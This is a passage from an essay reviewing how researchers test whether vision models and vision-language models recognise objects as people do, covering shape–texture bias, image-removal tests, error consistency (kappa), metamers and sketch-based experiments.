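Recent results on ordinary photographs still depend on the method. Kim and colleagues made cleaner images that isolate either shape or texture, and found that all six of the larger encoders they tested, from the OpenCLIP and DINOv2 families, favour shape, while ResNet-50 has almost no preference. But they used different categories for the two cues, such as clocks for shape and strawberries for texture, so their test is a more direct measure of which cues a model can use than of which it would follow when they conflict.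 *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) still finds that standard encoders favour texture on images where the cues conflict, and that guidance from language during training moves them towards shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) finds that models trained to generate images also lean towards shape, so the old contrast holds at most for plain classifiers.

### Asking for the other cue

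Vision-language models (VLMs) fall in between. Gavrikov and colleagues gave the conflict images to a range of VLMs from 2023 and early 2024, with the 16 categories as options, and measured shape biases from 53% to 74%. CLIP's encoder, which many of these systems contain, had a shape bias of about 60% when used alone. A VLM's shape bias could be up to 9.5 points lower or 7.4 points higher than its own encoder's, so the language model has some influence on which cue determines the label.

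The wording of the question also affects shape bias. Gavrikov and colleagues asked some models to identify the shape or the texture, and had another language model search for more effective wordings. These wordings moved the shape bias of one VLM, InternVL-Chat 1.1, as low as 49% and as high as 72%, with little change in how often it named one of the two cues. Pushing models towards texture was easier than towards shape. Instructions also affect people, whose shape bias fell from 96% to about 70% when Geirhos and colleagues told them to ignore the shape.

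This is better evidence of an available alternative than the rotated duck-rabbit, because the picture stays the same while the answer changes from "cat" to "elephant". But the question also changes, and someone asked about the texture can answer "elephant" while still seeing a cat. To show that the model had switched to seeing an elephant, an experimenter would have to find that other answers changed too, such as those about where the animal's trunk is.

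When asked a neutral question, LLaVA-NeXT 7B put nearly all its probability on one option. The shape and the texture were its two most probable answers in only 17.7% of cases.

### Taking the picture away

Another possible shortcut for a VLM is to answer from the words of the question. If someone asks what colour the banana is, "yellow" is a good answer even without seeing the picture. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) tested seven openly available VLMs on intact pictures, on damaged ones and with no picture at all. One of the tests, POPE, consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, so guessing scores about 50%. Another, A-OKVQA, requires general knowledge as well as the picture. These are the accuracies of two of the models.

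| Model and test | Intact image | 75% blacked out | 75% noise | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B, POPE | 96% | 81% | 60% | 50% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, POPE | 94% | 76% | 72% | 50% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, A-OKVQA | 90% | 72% | 73% | 51% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, A-OKVQA | 77% | 65% | 64% | 38% |

On POPE the models clearly need the image, since without it they do little or no better than chance. On A-OKVQA, some of their right answers don't depend on the image. Its questions normally have four options, so the 51% in the last column is about twice what guessing would give, although Lan and colleagues describe that whole column as near chance.

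The middle columns are harder to interpret. Lan and colleagues take them as a sign that the models rely less on fine visual detail than their scores suggest. But a kitchen may still be recognisable when three-quarters of the image is blacked out, and the spoon that the question is about may be in the quarter that remains.

They therefore also removed just the object that the question was about. When they blacked out only the object's pixels, Qwen3-VL-32B still answered that it was there 90% of the time, compared with 96% before. This is fairly reasonable, because a black patch in the shape of a baseball glove is decent evidence of a glove. Blacking out a whole rectangle around the object lowered the figure to 74%. The most informative test replaced the object with an unrelated one, so that the right answer was always "no". Six models still answered "yes" between 27% and 63% of the time. A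 model that reports a glove after it has been replaced with another object is presumably relying on the rest of the scene.

Lan and colleagues also added "unknown" as a possible answer. Six of the seven models almost never chose it when they were given no image, even though they had nothing to base any other answer on. Two of those six chose it about 80% of the time when the image was mostly noise.

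Words can bias a VLM's answer towards what usually goes with them, but in one experiment the image mattered more. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), six VLMs had to report the colour of something shown in an unusual colour. On clear images, they reported the colour actually shown in 64% to 79% of cases. Naming a thing with a well-known colour lowered that rate by only 4 to 9 percentage points.

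### Asking again

A single correct answer may also be lucky. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 commercial models, including the strongest available, on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four. Three in each family are variations with different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

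The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average was 85.8% when they had to be right consistently over repeated tries and across the variations. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. The figures therefore show that the remaining failures are mostly visual, but not how often models fail at easy questions in general.

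Some of the drop from about 97% to 86% is arithmetic rather than evidence about how the models see. If a model gets each question right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four in a row right only 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time. So it matters how the errors are distributed. A model that miscounts the mugs once in thirty tries, on any version of the picture, is making occasional slips, but one that always miscounts when the mugs stand in a circle and never when they stand in a row was probably relying on the row to count them.

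Consistency alone doesn't show much either. A model can rely consistently on the wrong feature, as the wolf classifier did with snow. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026) describes a "stability trap", in which a model wrongly keeps the same verdict when the evidence changes.

### Closed and broken squares

All these tests deal with particular shortcuts, and there might always be another that the experimenter has not thought of. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Machines Really See Objects in Images?*, try to build a task that no shortcut can solve. They compare two sealed boxes. One contains either water or ice, and you can tell which by feeling the box's temperature. The other contains a coin, and you have to open the box to find out whether it shows heads or tails, because no measurement from outside will tell you.

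They express the difference as a *syntactic distance*. Take two objects, o₁ and o₂, and a set A of permitted operations. Let f be a sequence of operations that turns o₂ into o₁, and g a sequence that turns o₁ into o₂. Write both sequences as strings of symbols and measure how much the strings differ, for example by counting the places where they disagree. The syntactic distance is the smallest difference that any such pair of sequences can achieve:

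d(o₁, o₂ | A) = min₍f, g₎ dist(str(f), str(g))

Ice becomes water by heating and water becomes ice by cooling, so the two sequences differ and the distance between them is positive. Turning a coin from heads to tails takes the same flip as turning it back, so the distance is zero. Peng and colleagues argue that a positive distance means there is some feature a classifier can exploit, whereas at distance zero it has to grasp the object as a whole. They put cats and dogs in the positive-distance group, because turning a picture of a dog into one of a cat might require adding stripes, and the reverse would require removing them.

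In a task at distance zero, each image is an N by N grid of random black and white pixels with the outline of a square in the middle. The outline is black or white, one pixel thick and N/2 pixels along each side. In half the images it is complete, and in the other half one of its pixels has the opposite colour. The classifier has to label the square as closed or broken.

Peng and colleagues trained three sizes of ResNet and three vision transformers on this task. The transformers, like LLaVA's encoder, work on patches. On small images the networks were right more than 99% of the time. As N grew, accuracy became unstable, then fell to about 50%, the level of guessing, and stayed there. This happened at values of N between 53 and 209 for the ResNets and between 37 and 89 for the transformers, depending on the network and the amount of training data. The ResNets could still tell a closed square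 from pure noise almost perfectly at every size tested. Peng and colleagues conclude that current architectures lack the global concept of a complete square.

Syntactic distance doesn't support this conclusion. Suppose the permitted operation is to flip a pixel from black to white or back. For any two black-and-white images of the same size, flipping the pixels where they differ turns either image into the other. The two sequences of operations are therefore identical, so the distance is zero for every pair of images, even a completely black one and a completely white one, which a light meter can tell apart. If the operation is instead to replace a pixel with a specified colour, the distance equals the number of pixels that differ, as Peng and colleagues prove. A closed square and the same square with one pixel changed are then at distance one. The distance therefore depends on the choice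 of permitted operations, and it can't show whether an image contains a local cue.

In a broken square, the wrong pixel differs from both its neighbours along the outline, which never happens in a closed outline. Since the outline is always in the same place for a given N, a program could label the squares correctly by checking three neighbouring pixels at a time, without processing the square as a whole.

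A network that correctly labels 99% of small test images with new random noise must have learnt something about the outline that carries over to new backgrounds. Peng and colleagues attribute this success to memorisation, but a 40-by-40 image has more than 1,500 random pixels, so a test image would practically never match one from training.

The collapse may also have happened because the networks were losing a very fine detail. Peng and colleagues resized all the images to 224 pixels a side before giving them to the ResNets and the main transformers. After resizing, the gap is about six pixels wide in an image that began at 37 pixels a side, but only about one pixel wide in an image that began at 209. The control task doesn't rule this explanation out, because telling a whole outline from noise doesn't require that detail. One result counts against it. A small transformer that received every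 original pixel separately collapsed even earlier, at N = 34, although it had no previous training on photographs. More data also helped a good deal. Eight times as many training images moved ResNet-50's collapse from 61 to 209, which looks more like a rule that is hard to learn from examples than a concept the networks can't acquire.

Peng and colleagues report no test on people, who might not do well. In a 200-by-200 image the outline has 396 pixels, and a person would probably miss one wrong pixel at a glance, though she could find it by magnifying the image and searching. She would see a square either way, just as people see a square in a dotted outline. Failing this test is therefore poor evidence that an observer doesn't see squares, and passing it isn't good evidence that one does, because a few lines of code that read the outline pixel by pixel would score 100% at any size.

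### Which patterns of labels count for more

Changing only what makes the label right is a good idea, although the squares don't show what Peng and colleagues want. It works better when people would notice the change. Suppose a model has labelled a thousand photographs of ducks correctly, but someone suspects that it relies on the pond. An experimenter can paint out the duck and leave the pond, which should change the label, or keep the duck and replace the pond with a car park, which should not. Passing both tests on many pictures is much better evidence than another thousand correct labels, because a model that relied on the pond would get all the edited pictures wrong. Lan and colleagues did half of such a test when they replaced objects, and the models often failed it.

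Removing cues from a whole set of images is less precise but covers more of the rules a model might be using, including some nobody has named. If the model stays accurate without colour and texture, no rule that needs either of them can fully explain its accuracy.

Images in new styles provide a similar test. A woodcut of a duck lacks the feather texture of a photograph, and a picture of a plastic duck has no pond in the background, so labelling both correctly rules out many shortcuts. However, it is hard to be sure that a style is new to a model trained on pictures from the web, and the training data may include famous figures such as the duck-rabbit along with their explanations.

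Repeated trials are useful mainly alongside the other tests, to show whether the model fails on the car park consistently or only occasionally.

Doing well on all of this would be strong evidence that a model classifies pictures as pictures of ducks, rather than merely responding to something that tends to accompany ducks. It would not yet show seeing-as, because Wittgenstein's aspect-blind man could give all the same labels.

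## What agreement with human observers can show

A model that labels ducks correctly may do so differently from people, and its mistakes can reveal the difference. If the model sees what people see in a photograph, it should presumably make more mistakes and be less certain on photographs that people find hard, such as one of a duck half hidden in reeds. Agreement on easy pictures shows little, because two observers who are nearly always right will nearly always agree.

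### Counting shared errors

In 2020 Robert Geirhos and colleagues proposed a measure called *error consistency*, which is how far two observers err on the same images, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. It uses a statistic that Jacob Cohen published in 1960:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers agree on an image if both label it correctly or both get it wrong. The expected agreement is how often they would agree if their errors were independent. κ is 1 if they err on exactly the same images, 0 if they share only as many errors as chance would produce, and negative if they share fewer.

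Suppose a model labels 90 out of 100 photographs correctly and a person labels 80 correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the photographs and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, so the expected agreement is 0.74. If they are actually both right on 75 photographs and both wrong on five, instead of the two expected by chance, the observed agreement is 0.80 and κ = (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.23.

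This pair could never reach a κ of 1. Even if the person misclassified all ten photographs that the model did, she would still misclassify ten others, so they could agree on at most 90 photographs. The highest possible κ is therefore (0.90 − 0.74) / 0.26 ≈ 0.62. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that this makes κ hard to interpret when accuracies differ. If exactly one of the observers makes no errors, κ is 0 regardless of the other's accuracy.

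They also explain what a value of κ means. Imagine that the model copies the person's result, right or wrong, on a fraction c of the images and responds independently on the rest. If the two are equally accurate, κ is equal to c. If the person's accuracy is a and the model's is b, then

κ = c × (1 − a² − (1 − a)²) / (1 − ab − (1 − a)(1 − b))

In the example, the factor after c is 0.32 / 0.26 ≈ 1.23, so a κ of 0.23 is what we would see if the model had copied about 19% of the person's results.

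κ takes no account of which wrong label an observer gives. If a person calls a bear a dog and the model calls it an oven, they count as agreeing. That is a serious limitation for a question about seeing-as, because two observers who both take a bear for a dog have more in common than two who merely fail to recognise it.

### Too few pictures

If the model and the person shared six errors instead of five, κ would rise from 0.23 to 0.31, and with four it would fall to 0.15. A single photograph can therefore change κ noticeably, yet researchers had usually published κ without estimating its uncertainty. Klein and colleagues estimate it by resampling. They draw images at random from the experiment, allowing repeats, until they have as many as the experiment had, and compute κ again. They repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the values as a confidence interval.

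In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 images, roughly as large as the gap that Geirhos and colleagues had reported between people and machines. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 images per observer, difficult enough that accuracy is around 75%.

They then reanalysed results from 52 models that had labelled distorted photographs. People still agreed with one another more than the models agreed with people, so the main finding held. The ranking of the models was much less certain, because every model's interval overlapped a neighbour's. On Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by their similarity to brains and human behaviour, any of the top ten except the leader could have been second.

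The models may be much less erratic than these scores imply. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), six VLMs each did the same path-following task three times, and κ between runs of the same model ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. When two runs both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence of eight colours 42% to 74% of the time. Naming objects is a different task, but the result suggests that low agreement with people doesn't come only from random slips by the model.

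### Silhouettes

In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on four tasks that involve grouping what one sees: naming the object in a black silhouette, picking the odd one out of three colours, picking the odd one out of three objects, and counting the colours in a scatterplot. The human data came from earlier studies. Only the silhouette task had both right answers and a record of each person's responses, so κ is available only for that task.

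Ten people had labelled the 80 silhouettes, choosing from 16 kinds of object. On average they were right 71.9% of the time, and the average κ between two of them was 0.49. Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the people, but only four of these (the first four in the table) agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other.

| Observer | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.49 |
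| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1% | 0.49 |
| CLIP's image encoder | 75.0% | 0.45 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.0% | 0.45 |
| SigLIP, an encoder similar to CLIP | 83.8% | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 0.33 |

In this study, a model's accuracy was a poor guide to its κ. Claude Opus 4.7 was more accurate than its predecessor but had a much lower κ. Among the openly available VLMs, LLaVA-1.5 agreed most with people even though it was the least accurate.

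The count of four is not very reliable, because 80 images are far fewer than Klein and colleagues recommend. Two Gemini models missed the human value by only about 0.01, and a different set of 80 silhouettes could easily have changed the list. A safer conclusion is that most of the accurate models fall somewhat short of the human value. The other 30 had a median κ of 78% of that value.

A model that agreed with people about silhouettes also didn't necessarily agree with them on other tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest κ for silhouettes, but it picked the same odd object out of three as people did in only 40% of cases. Always choosing the same position would have scored 39%. CLIP's encoder scored 50%, but the comparison favours it because it received the three objects as separate images. The VLMs had to find them in one numbered picture and reply with a number, and a VLM might fail at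 that even if it represents the objects much as people do.

### Distorted photographs

Many older tests used blurred or noisy photographs, which training sets collected from the web probably include. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced six highly artificial distortions. One rebuilds a photograph out of many small pictures, and another covers it with patches of other images. Nineteen people labelled such images in 11,400 trials. The best models matched or beat the best people, but κ between models and people ranged only from 0 to 0.4, similar to the range for older models.

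Li and colleagues conclude that the best models use "super-human strategies", and that these probably include relying on the background. This is plausible, but κ alone doesn't establish it. On three of the distortions the best model was far more accurate than the best person, and a difference in accuracy limits how high κ can be, even if both observers work in the same way.

Combining results from mild and severe distortions can also hide differences between models. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) sorted 65 combinations of distortion type and strength by how much they reduced human accuracy. Convolutional networks agreed with people better than vision transformers did on mild distortions, but vision transformers agreed better on severe ones. The VLMs tested, which were CLIP and BLIP models, agreed well with people on both. On the most extreme distortions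 people were only guessing, so agreement with them was uninformative.

Xu and colleagues also measured how often two observers who were both wrong gave the same wrong label. When the contrast was very low, people and models largely agreed on which images were too hard but gave different wrong answers. On mild distortions, however, several models matched people's wrong labels nearly as often as people matched each other's, so some images apparently lead people and models to the same mistake.

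The convolutional networks may have agreed with people on mildly distorted images even though the networks relied on texture and people relied on shape. Shape and texture usually go together in photographs, so observers who rely on different cues will often give the same answer. Heavy blur or noise can destroy the texture and leave some of the shape, and under these conditions the networks' κ with people fell almost to zero. Xu and colleagues point out that people may also use texture when an image is only slightly degraded, in which case the agreement on mild distortions came partly from using the same cue.

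They found no model that came close to the agreement among people. The four models that came close on silhouettes are newer and much larger, so the gap is evidently not permanent, at least on that task.

### Hesitating where people disagree

κ needs a right answer, and the duck-rabbit doesn't have one. For pictures like this, a researcher can instead compare a model's uncertainty with the extent to which people disagree about the label.

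*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) compares eight fairly small classifiers with human observers on two collections of images. One contains 10,000 tiny photographs of animals and vehicles, each labelled by 51 people. The other contains 3,572 faces, with up to ten people judging the emotion in each. On 50.4% of the photographs and 33.5% of the faces, all eight classifiers gave the same label although the people were divided.

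The first figure is less bad than it sounds, because one dissenter among 51 people was enough for an image to count as dividing them. If each person accidentally mislabelled a random 1% of the photographs, about 40% of the photographs (1 − 0.99⁵¹) would have at least one dissenter, even if none were ambiguous. With the same error rate, eight classifiers would disagree on only about 8%.

The correlations between a single classifier's uncertainty and the degree of human disagreement are more informative. They ranged from 0.24 to 0.35 for the photographs and from 0.41 to 0.55 for the faces. The classifiers were generally less certain about pictures that people disagreed on, but not reliably so. Singh and Pakrashi attribute this unreliability to training with a single label per picture, which gave the classifiers no information about which pictures were ambiguous.

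But people can disagree without any of them hesitating. If 26 of 51 people call a drawing a duck and 25 call it a rabbit, each may have answered immediately and with complete confidence. A model that gives the two animals probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 resembles the group, but possibly nobody in it. One that gives "duck" 0.99 might respond just as many of the individuals did. So even a perfect correlation would not show that the model can see the drawing in both ways.

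### Blurring the picture

A model's κ with people can rise without any change to the model. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the test images before giving them to a large version of CLIP, and compared its errors with those of people who had seen the unblurred images. The model's κ with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, while κ among people was 0.43. Its accuracy fell from 78% to 72% and its preference for shape over texture rose from 60% to 96%, so that both matched the human average.

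The previous record, 0.31, belonged to Imagen, a model that generates pictures. Imagen first shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. When Wolff and colleagues shrank CLIP's images to that size and enlarged them again, CLIP's κ was 0.35. The loss of detail is therefore enough to explain Imagen's advantage, which some researchers had suggested came from learning to generate images.

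Blurring seems to help because people also received less detail. They saw each image for only a fifth of a second, followed by a pattern of noise, and human vision is not very sensitive to fine detail at such short exposures. The blur that worked best roughly matched measurements of this sensitivity.

Blurring the input can raise κ this much without changing the model's weights, so the blur can't have taught the model anything about what dogs or clocks look like. Part of the original gap must have come from the information the model received rather than from what it did with that information. Similarly, a woman who takes off her glasses will make different mistakes about birds without changing her idea of a duck.

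The blur removed a real difference between the two experiments. A comparison of how people and models interpret what they receive should give them similar information, so 0.37 is a fairer score than 0.28 for that purpose. The change in κ is therefore not a strong reason to dismiss the measure as too easy to manipulate. Blurring the images even more lowered κ again, so degrading the input does not automatically make a model look more human.

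Wolff and colleagues chose the best amount of blur using the same human responses on which they scored the model, which could be a problem. However, κ was still 0.365 when they used a filter based directly on the earlier measurements of human sensitivity. The difference in accuracy alone doesn't explain the low original κ. Going by these averages, an observer with 78% accuracy could reach a κ of about 0.84 with one at 72%.

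### Metamers

Shared errors show only which images an observer finds hard. Researchers can also test which images an observer treats as the same. A mixture of red and green light can look identical to pure yellow light, because both have the same effect on the three types of colour receptor in the eye. Vision scientists call such pairs *metamers*. Two images are metamers for a model if they differ physically but the model processes them as the same.

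Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers as follows. They gave a network a photograph x and recorded its activations f(x) at a chosen stage. Then they started from an image x′ of random noise and repeatedly adjusted its pixels, keeping the weights fixed, to make this distance as small as possible:

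‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

They accepted the result only if the activations matched far better than those of two random photographs and the network gave x′ the same label as x. In these networks each stage depends only on the one before, so activations that match at one stage also match at every later stage, though they may differ at earlier ones.

In each of the main experiments, about twenty people sorted such images into 16 kinds. Metamers from early stages looked much like the original photographs. Those from late stages mostly looked like noise, and for the last stages people did little better than the 1 in 16 expected by chance. Their wrong answers showed no reliable pattern. The networks recognised the metamers as well as the photographs, as intended.

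This happened with all ten standard image classifiers that Feather and colleagues tested, and also with networks that had learnt without labels. Training a network to rely less on texture made no difference, but adversarial training helped. In this procedure, the trainer alters images slightly in ways designed to cause errors, and the network learns to label them correctly anyway. People recognised the metamers of these networks more often, though still less often than ordinary photographs.

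People tended to recognise the metamers that other networks also recognised. This suggests that much of what makes a late-stage metamer unrecognisable is specific to one network. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* by adjusting each image to match several networks at once. When the metamers matched a late stage of four convolutional networks, other models still recognised them fairly well. They recognised metamers made from groups of transformers less well. Lukas and colleagues evaluated the images with other models and measures of image quality, but did not test them on people.

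Suppose a network has the same late activations for a photograph of a duck and for a patch of noise. Nothing after that stage can distinguish the two, so the state that leads to the label "duck" also occurs for an image in which nobody would see a duck. This doesn't show that the network never sees ducks, just as seeing a flash of light when you press on your closed eyelid doesn't show that you never see real light. Researchers find such matching images, called metamers, by deliberate search, and a network would practically never encounter one otherwise. Someone who thinks that a state stands for whatever normally causes it could therefore still say that this one stands for ducks. It is harder to argue that the network sees ducks in the way people do, because people's recognition depends on features that the network's late stages have lost.

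Passing the test would not prove much either, because a network could pass and still react strongly to changes that people ignore. Feather and colleagues describe passing as a necessary condition for sharing human invariances, the changes that make no difference to what people recognise.

Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2025), in *MAME*, looked for human metamers directly. Their program gradually altered a photograph along directions taken from a network's features, and used people's answers to measure how large each change had to be for them to notice it. People were less sensitive to changes in low-level features, which come from the early stages of the network, than in high-level ones. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network matches human vision less well at the low level.

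This is compatible with the earlier result, in which late stages caused the most trouble, because the two experiments asked people different questions. Kamao and colleagues asked whether people could tell two images apart, but someone can see a duck whether or not they notice a slight change in the texture of its feathers. Feather and colleagues asked what kind of thing an image showed, and the late stages matter more for questions about kinds.

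### How much agreement should count

Two observers can make the same mistakes while relying on different cues. Suppose a person recognises ducks by their shape and a model recognises them by the pond, and some of the photographs were taken in thick fog. The fog hides both the duck and the pond, so both observers fail on the same photographs and κ is high. Agreement between descriptions can mislead in the same way. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) compares models' descriptions of scenes with people's and finds signs that recent models sometimes rely on different parts of the image than people do.

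Conversely, a system could see ducks without making human mistakes. κ is defined so that a classifier that was always right would score 0 with any person who sometimes erred. An experienced radiologist finds tumours in scans where students miss them, and her disagreement with the students is no reason to doubt that she sees tumours. People also differ among themselves. Among the ten who labelled the silhouettes, κ between two people ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. Some of this spread is probably due to the small number of images, but even a κ of 0.15 doesn't show that one of the two people doesn't see bears or bicycles. So a low score for a model needs support from other evidence, such as the finding that the model still reports an object after someone has replaced it.

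Sharing a *specific* mistake is better evidence than sharing a difficulty. When a person and a model both label a duck "duck", the obvious explanation is that the picture shows one. If both label driftwood "crocodile", there is no crocodile to explain the agreement, so something about the wood must have led both to that answer. An experimenter could then paint out the knot that people take for an eye. If people and the model both stop answering "crocodile", they were probably relying on the same part of the picture. Such a mistake also comes closer to seeing-as, since the driftwood could just as well have been seen as driftwood.

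Even then, a model trained on captions from the web might have learnt the mistake from people. If thousands of visitors have posted photographs of the same log and called it a crocodile, the model may only be reproducing their captions. The experimenter would do better to photograph driftwood that nobody has posted.

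## What drawing can show

As Wittgenstein noticed, an exact copy of the duck-rabbit has the same lines whichever animal the person copying it sees. Copying only requires putting every line in the right place, which a photocopier can do without seeing either animal. So although asking a model to draw seems to avoid relying on names it may have learnt from captions, an exact copy can't show what the model sees the image as.

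Other requests can bring out the difference. The small notch in the back of the duck's head is the rabbit's mouth. Someone asked to redraw the figure in as few lines as possible will probably keep the notch if she sees a rabbit, but may drop it if she sees a duck. If she is asked to add the rest of the animal, she will draw paws or wings, depending on which animal she sees. If she is asked to find a similar picture, she will pick a rabbit or a duck. An experimenter can likewise ask a model to copy, simplify or complete the figure, or to choose a match for it.

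### Copying

A finished copy doesn't show the order in which someone drew the lines, and that order might depend on which aspect the person saw. Someone who sees a duck may draw the bill as one part, while someone who sees a rabbit may draw two ears.

Utintu, Bourouis and colleagues (2026), in *What Sketches Tell Us about LVLMs*, gave nine VLMs a sketch, the name of the object and a shuffled list of its parts, and asked them to put the parts in the order the artist had drawn them. People nearly always draw the parts of a coffee cup in the same order, but the order varies a lot for pigs and angels. The models matched the human order better for the kinds of object that people draw in a consistent order, with an average correlation of 0.58.

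At least one of the models didn't need the drawing to work out the order. Utintu and colleagues repeated the test on two of them with a blank canvas and with no image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 0.79 for putting pairs of parts in the human order with the sketch, 0.79 with the blank canvas and 0.83 with no image. It had evidently learned from language how people draw coffee cups. When the researchers asked about parts that weren't in the sketch, the models answered as if they were, and one placed the bell of an airplane at the top of its wing. Any drawing test that names the object in its instructions has this weakness, so an experimenter should leave the name out and include a trial with a blank page.

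### Simplifying

*SEVA* (Mukherjee, Huey and colleagues, 2023) collected about 90,000 sketches of 128 kinds of object. The 5,563 people who drew them worked from photographs and had 4, 8, 16 or 32 seconds for each sketch. Another experiment asked 1,709 people to label 8,192 of the sketches, choosing from 1,854 words and making up to five guesses per sketch. The intended word made up 3% of the guesses for four-second sketches and 20% for 32-second ones. These figures are low partly because only one of a person's guesses about a sketch can be right.

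Mukherjee and colleagues trained a probe on the late activations of each of 17 vision models to get labels for the sketches. The probes had only the 128 correct words to choose from, so their accuracy isn't comparable with people's. The researchers therefore compared people and models on which sketches were hard to label, how widely the answers varied, and how close in meaning the wrong answers were to the right one. People and models both gave more varied answers to sparser sketches. But on all three measures, even the closest model resembled people less than people resembled one another.

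Those models date from 2023 or earlier, but *O3SLM* (Gupta, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2025) reports that large VLMs still struggle with hand-drawn sketches. It attributes this to a shortage of training data that combines sketches with photographs and instructions.

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested CLIPasso, a drawing program that adjusts a fixed number of curves until CLIP's activations for the sketch are close to its activations for a photograph. This resembles the search for metamers, except that the program can use only pen strokes. CLIPasso made 8,192 sketches with 4, 8, 16 or 32 strokes each, and 1,481 people labelled them. People gave the detailed sketches much the same range of labels as they gave human sketches of the same things, but the labels diverged when the sketches were sparse.

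The sparse sketches are the better test. With 32 strokes, a program can follow most of the edges in a photograph of a rabbit and produce something close to a copy, which people will recognise even if the program treats ears and shadows alike. With four strokes, it has to leave out nearly everything. A person who wants others to see a rabbit will probably use two of them for the ears, while a program that follows the longest edges might use them for the back. Similarly, the complete duck-rabbit drawing fits both animals, and only leaving out some of its lines can favour one of them.

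However, CLIPasso's choice of strokes may not explain all the divergence. People's answers to sparse sketches vary more, so two samples of answers will differ more by chance. Also, four strokes are not equivalent to four seconds of drawing.

*SEA* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives a high score to a sketch that is recognisable with few parts. It lists the parts that people typically draw for each kind of object, such as a zebra's stripes and ears. A VLM checks how many of them a sketch contains, and a classifier estimates how recognisable the sketch is. One eight-second sketch of a giraffe from SEVA contained 27% of the listed parts, and the classifier gave "giraffe" a probability of 0.93. A 16-second sketch contained 33% of the parts, but the probability was only 0.38, so it matters which parts the artist keeps as well as how many.

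An experimenter could make one list for ducks and another for rabbits, and check which list a model's simplified duck-rabbit fits better. People should do the checking, because if a VLM does it, the result depends on how that VLM sees the sketch.

### Completing

In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) had image generators redraw the duck-rabbit with the prompt "an image of a duck" or "an image of a rabbit". The generators drew a duck facing left or a rabbit facing right, each where people see it in the original. They also drew a face in the right place and pose on pictures in which people tend to see one, such as a picture of a rock.

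Jaini and colleagues take this as evidence that the generators "understand" the illusion. It is better evidence than a name, because the same lines have to become a bill in one picture and ears in the other. But the prompt named the animal, so the result can't show which animal the generator would have drawn without it. The pose could also come from the outline. A generator that keeps the rough shape of its input, and has to fit a duck into it, will tend to put the bill where something long sticks out. Asking for a teapot would be a useful control, because if the generator put the spout there just as neatly, it would have shown a general skill at fitting things to outlines.

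*PainterBench* (Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender, 2026) let models choose what to draw. Fourteen models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, received a canvas with either a few strokes or the outline of an object, such as a pair of scissors. Each had to work the shape into the most original drawing it could, using commands for lines, circles and so on, and received an image of the canvas after every turn. Each model drew on each of 30 shapes five times. People rated the results alongside 300 human drawings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models averaged 0.56 for creativity and the human drawings 0.41, but for recognisability the models averaged 0.45 and the human drawings 0.53. GPT-6 Astra beat the human average on both, with 0.81 for creativity and 0.73 for recognisability.

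A model may be able to draw recognisable things even if nobody recognises a particular drawing it makes. The recognisability of GPT-5.6 Luna's drawings rose from 0.35 to 0.52 when the instructions asked for something a viewer could identify.

The models also kept returning to the same subjects, which is more worrying for a test of seeing-as. Mistral Large 3 drew a robot in half of its 150 trials, and GPT-6 Astra drew a snail in 24% of its trials. If a model would have drawn a robot around almost any shape, the robot is no evidence of how it saw this one. Titles aren't much help either. Qwen3.5-9B titled one work "Fish Shimmering with Geometric Movement" although all its drawing commands had failed and the canvas contained only the starting shape. An experimenter who used the duck-rabbit's head as a starting shape would need to know what the same model adds to an ordinary duck's head, an ordinary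 rabbit's head and a blank canvas.

Completion can also work without words. A masked autoencoder is a network that learns to fill in hidden patches of pictures. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World*, hid part of one side of a cross, so that the visible pixels fitted either a straight edge that continued the nearby lines or an arm that matched the one opposite. Over 72 versions of the figure, the network's completions were on average closer to the arm. The researchers then trained it further on 100,000 pictures altered to disrupt the overall form of objects while keeping much of their texture. After this training, its completions were closer to the straight edge. When the further training used the unaltered pictures instead, they were still closer to the arm.

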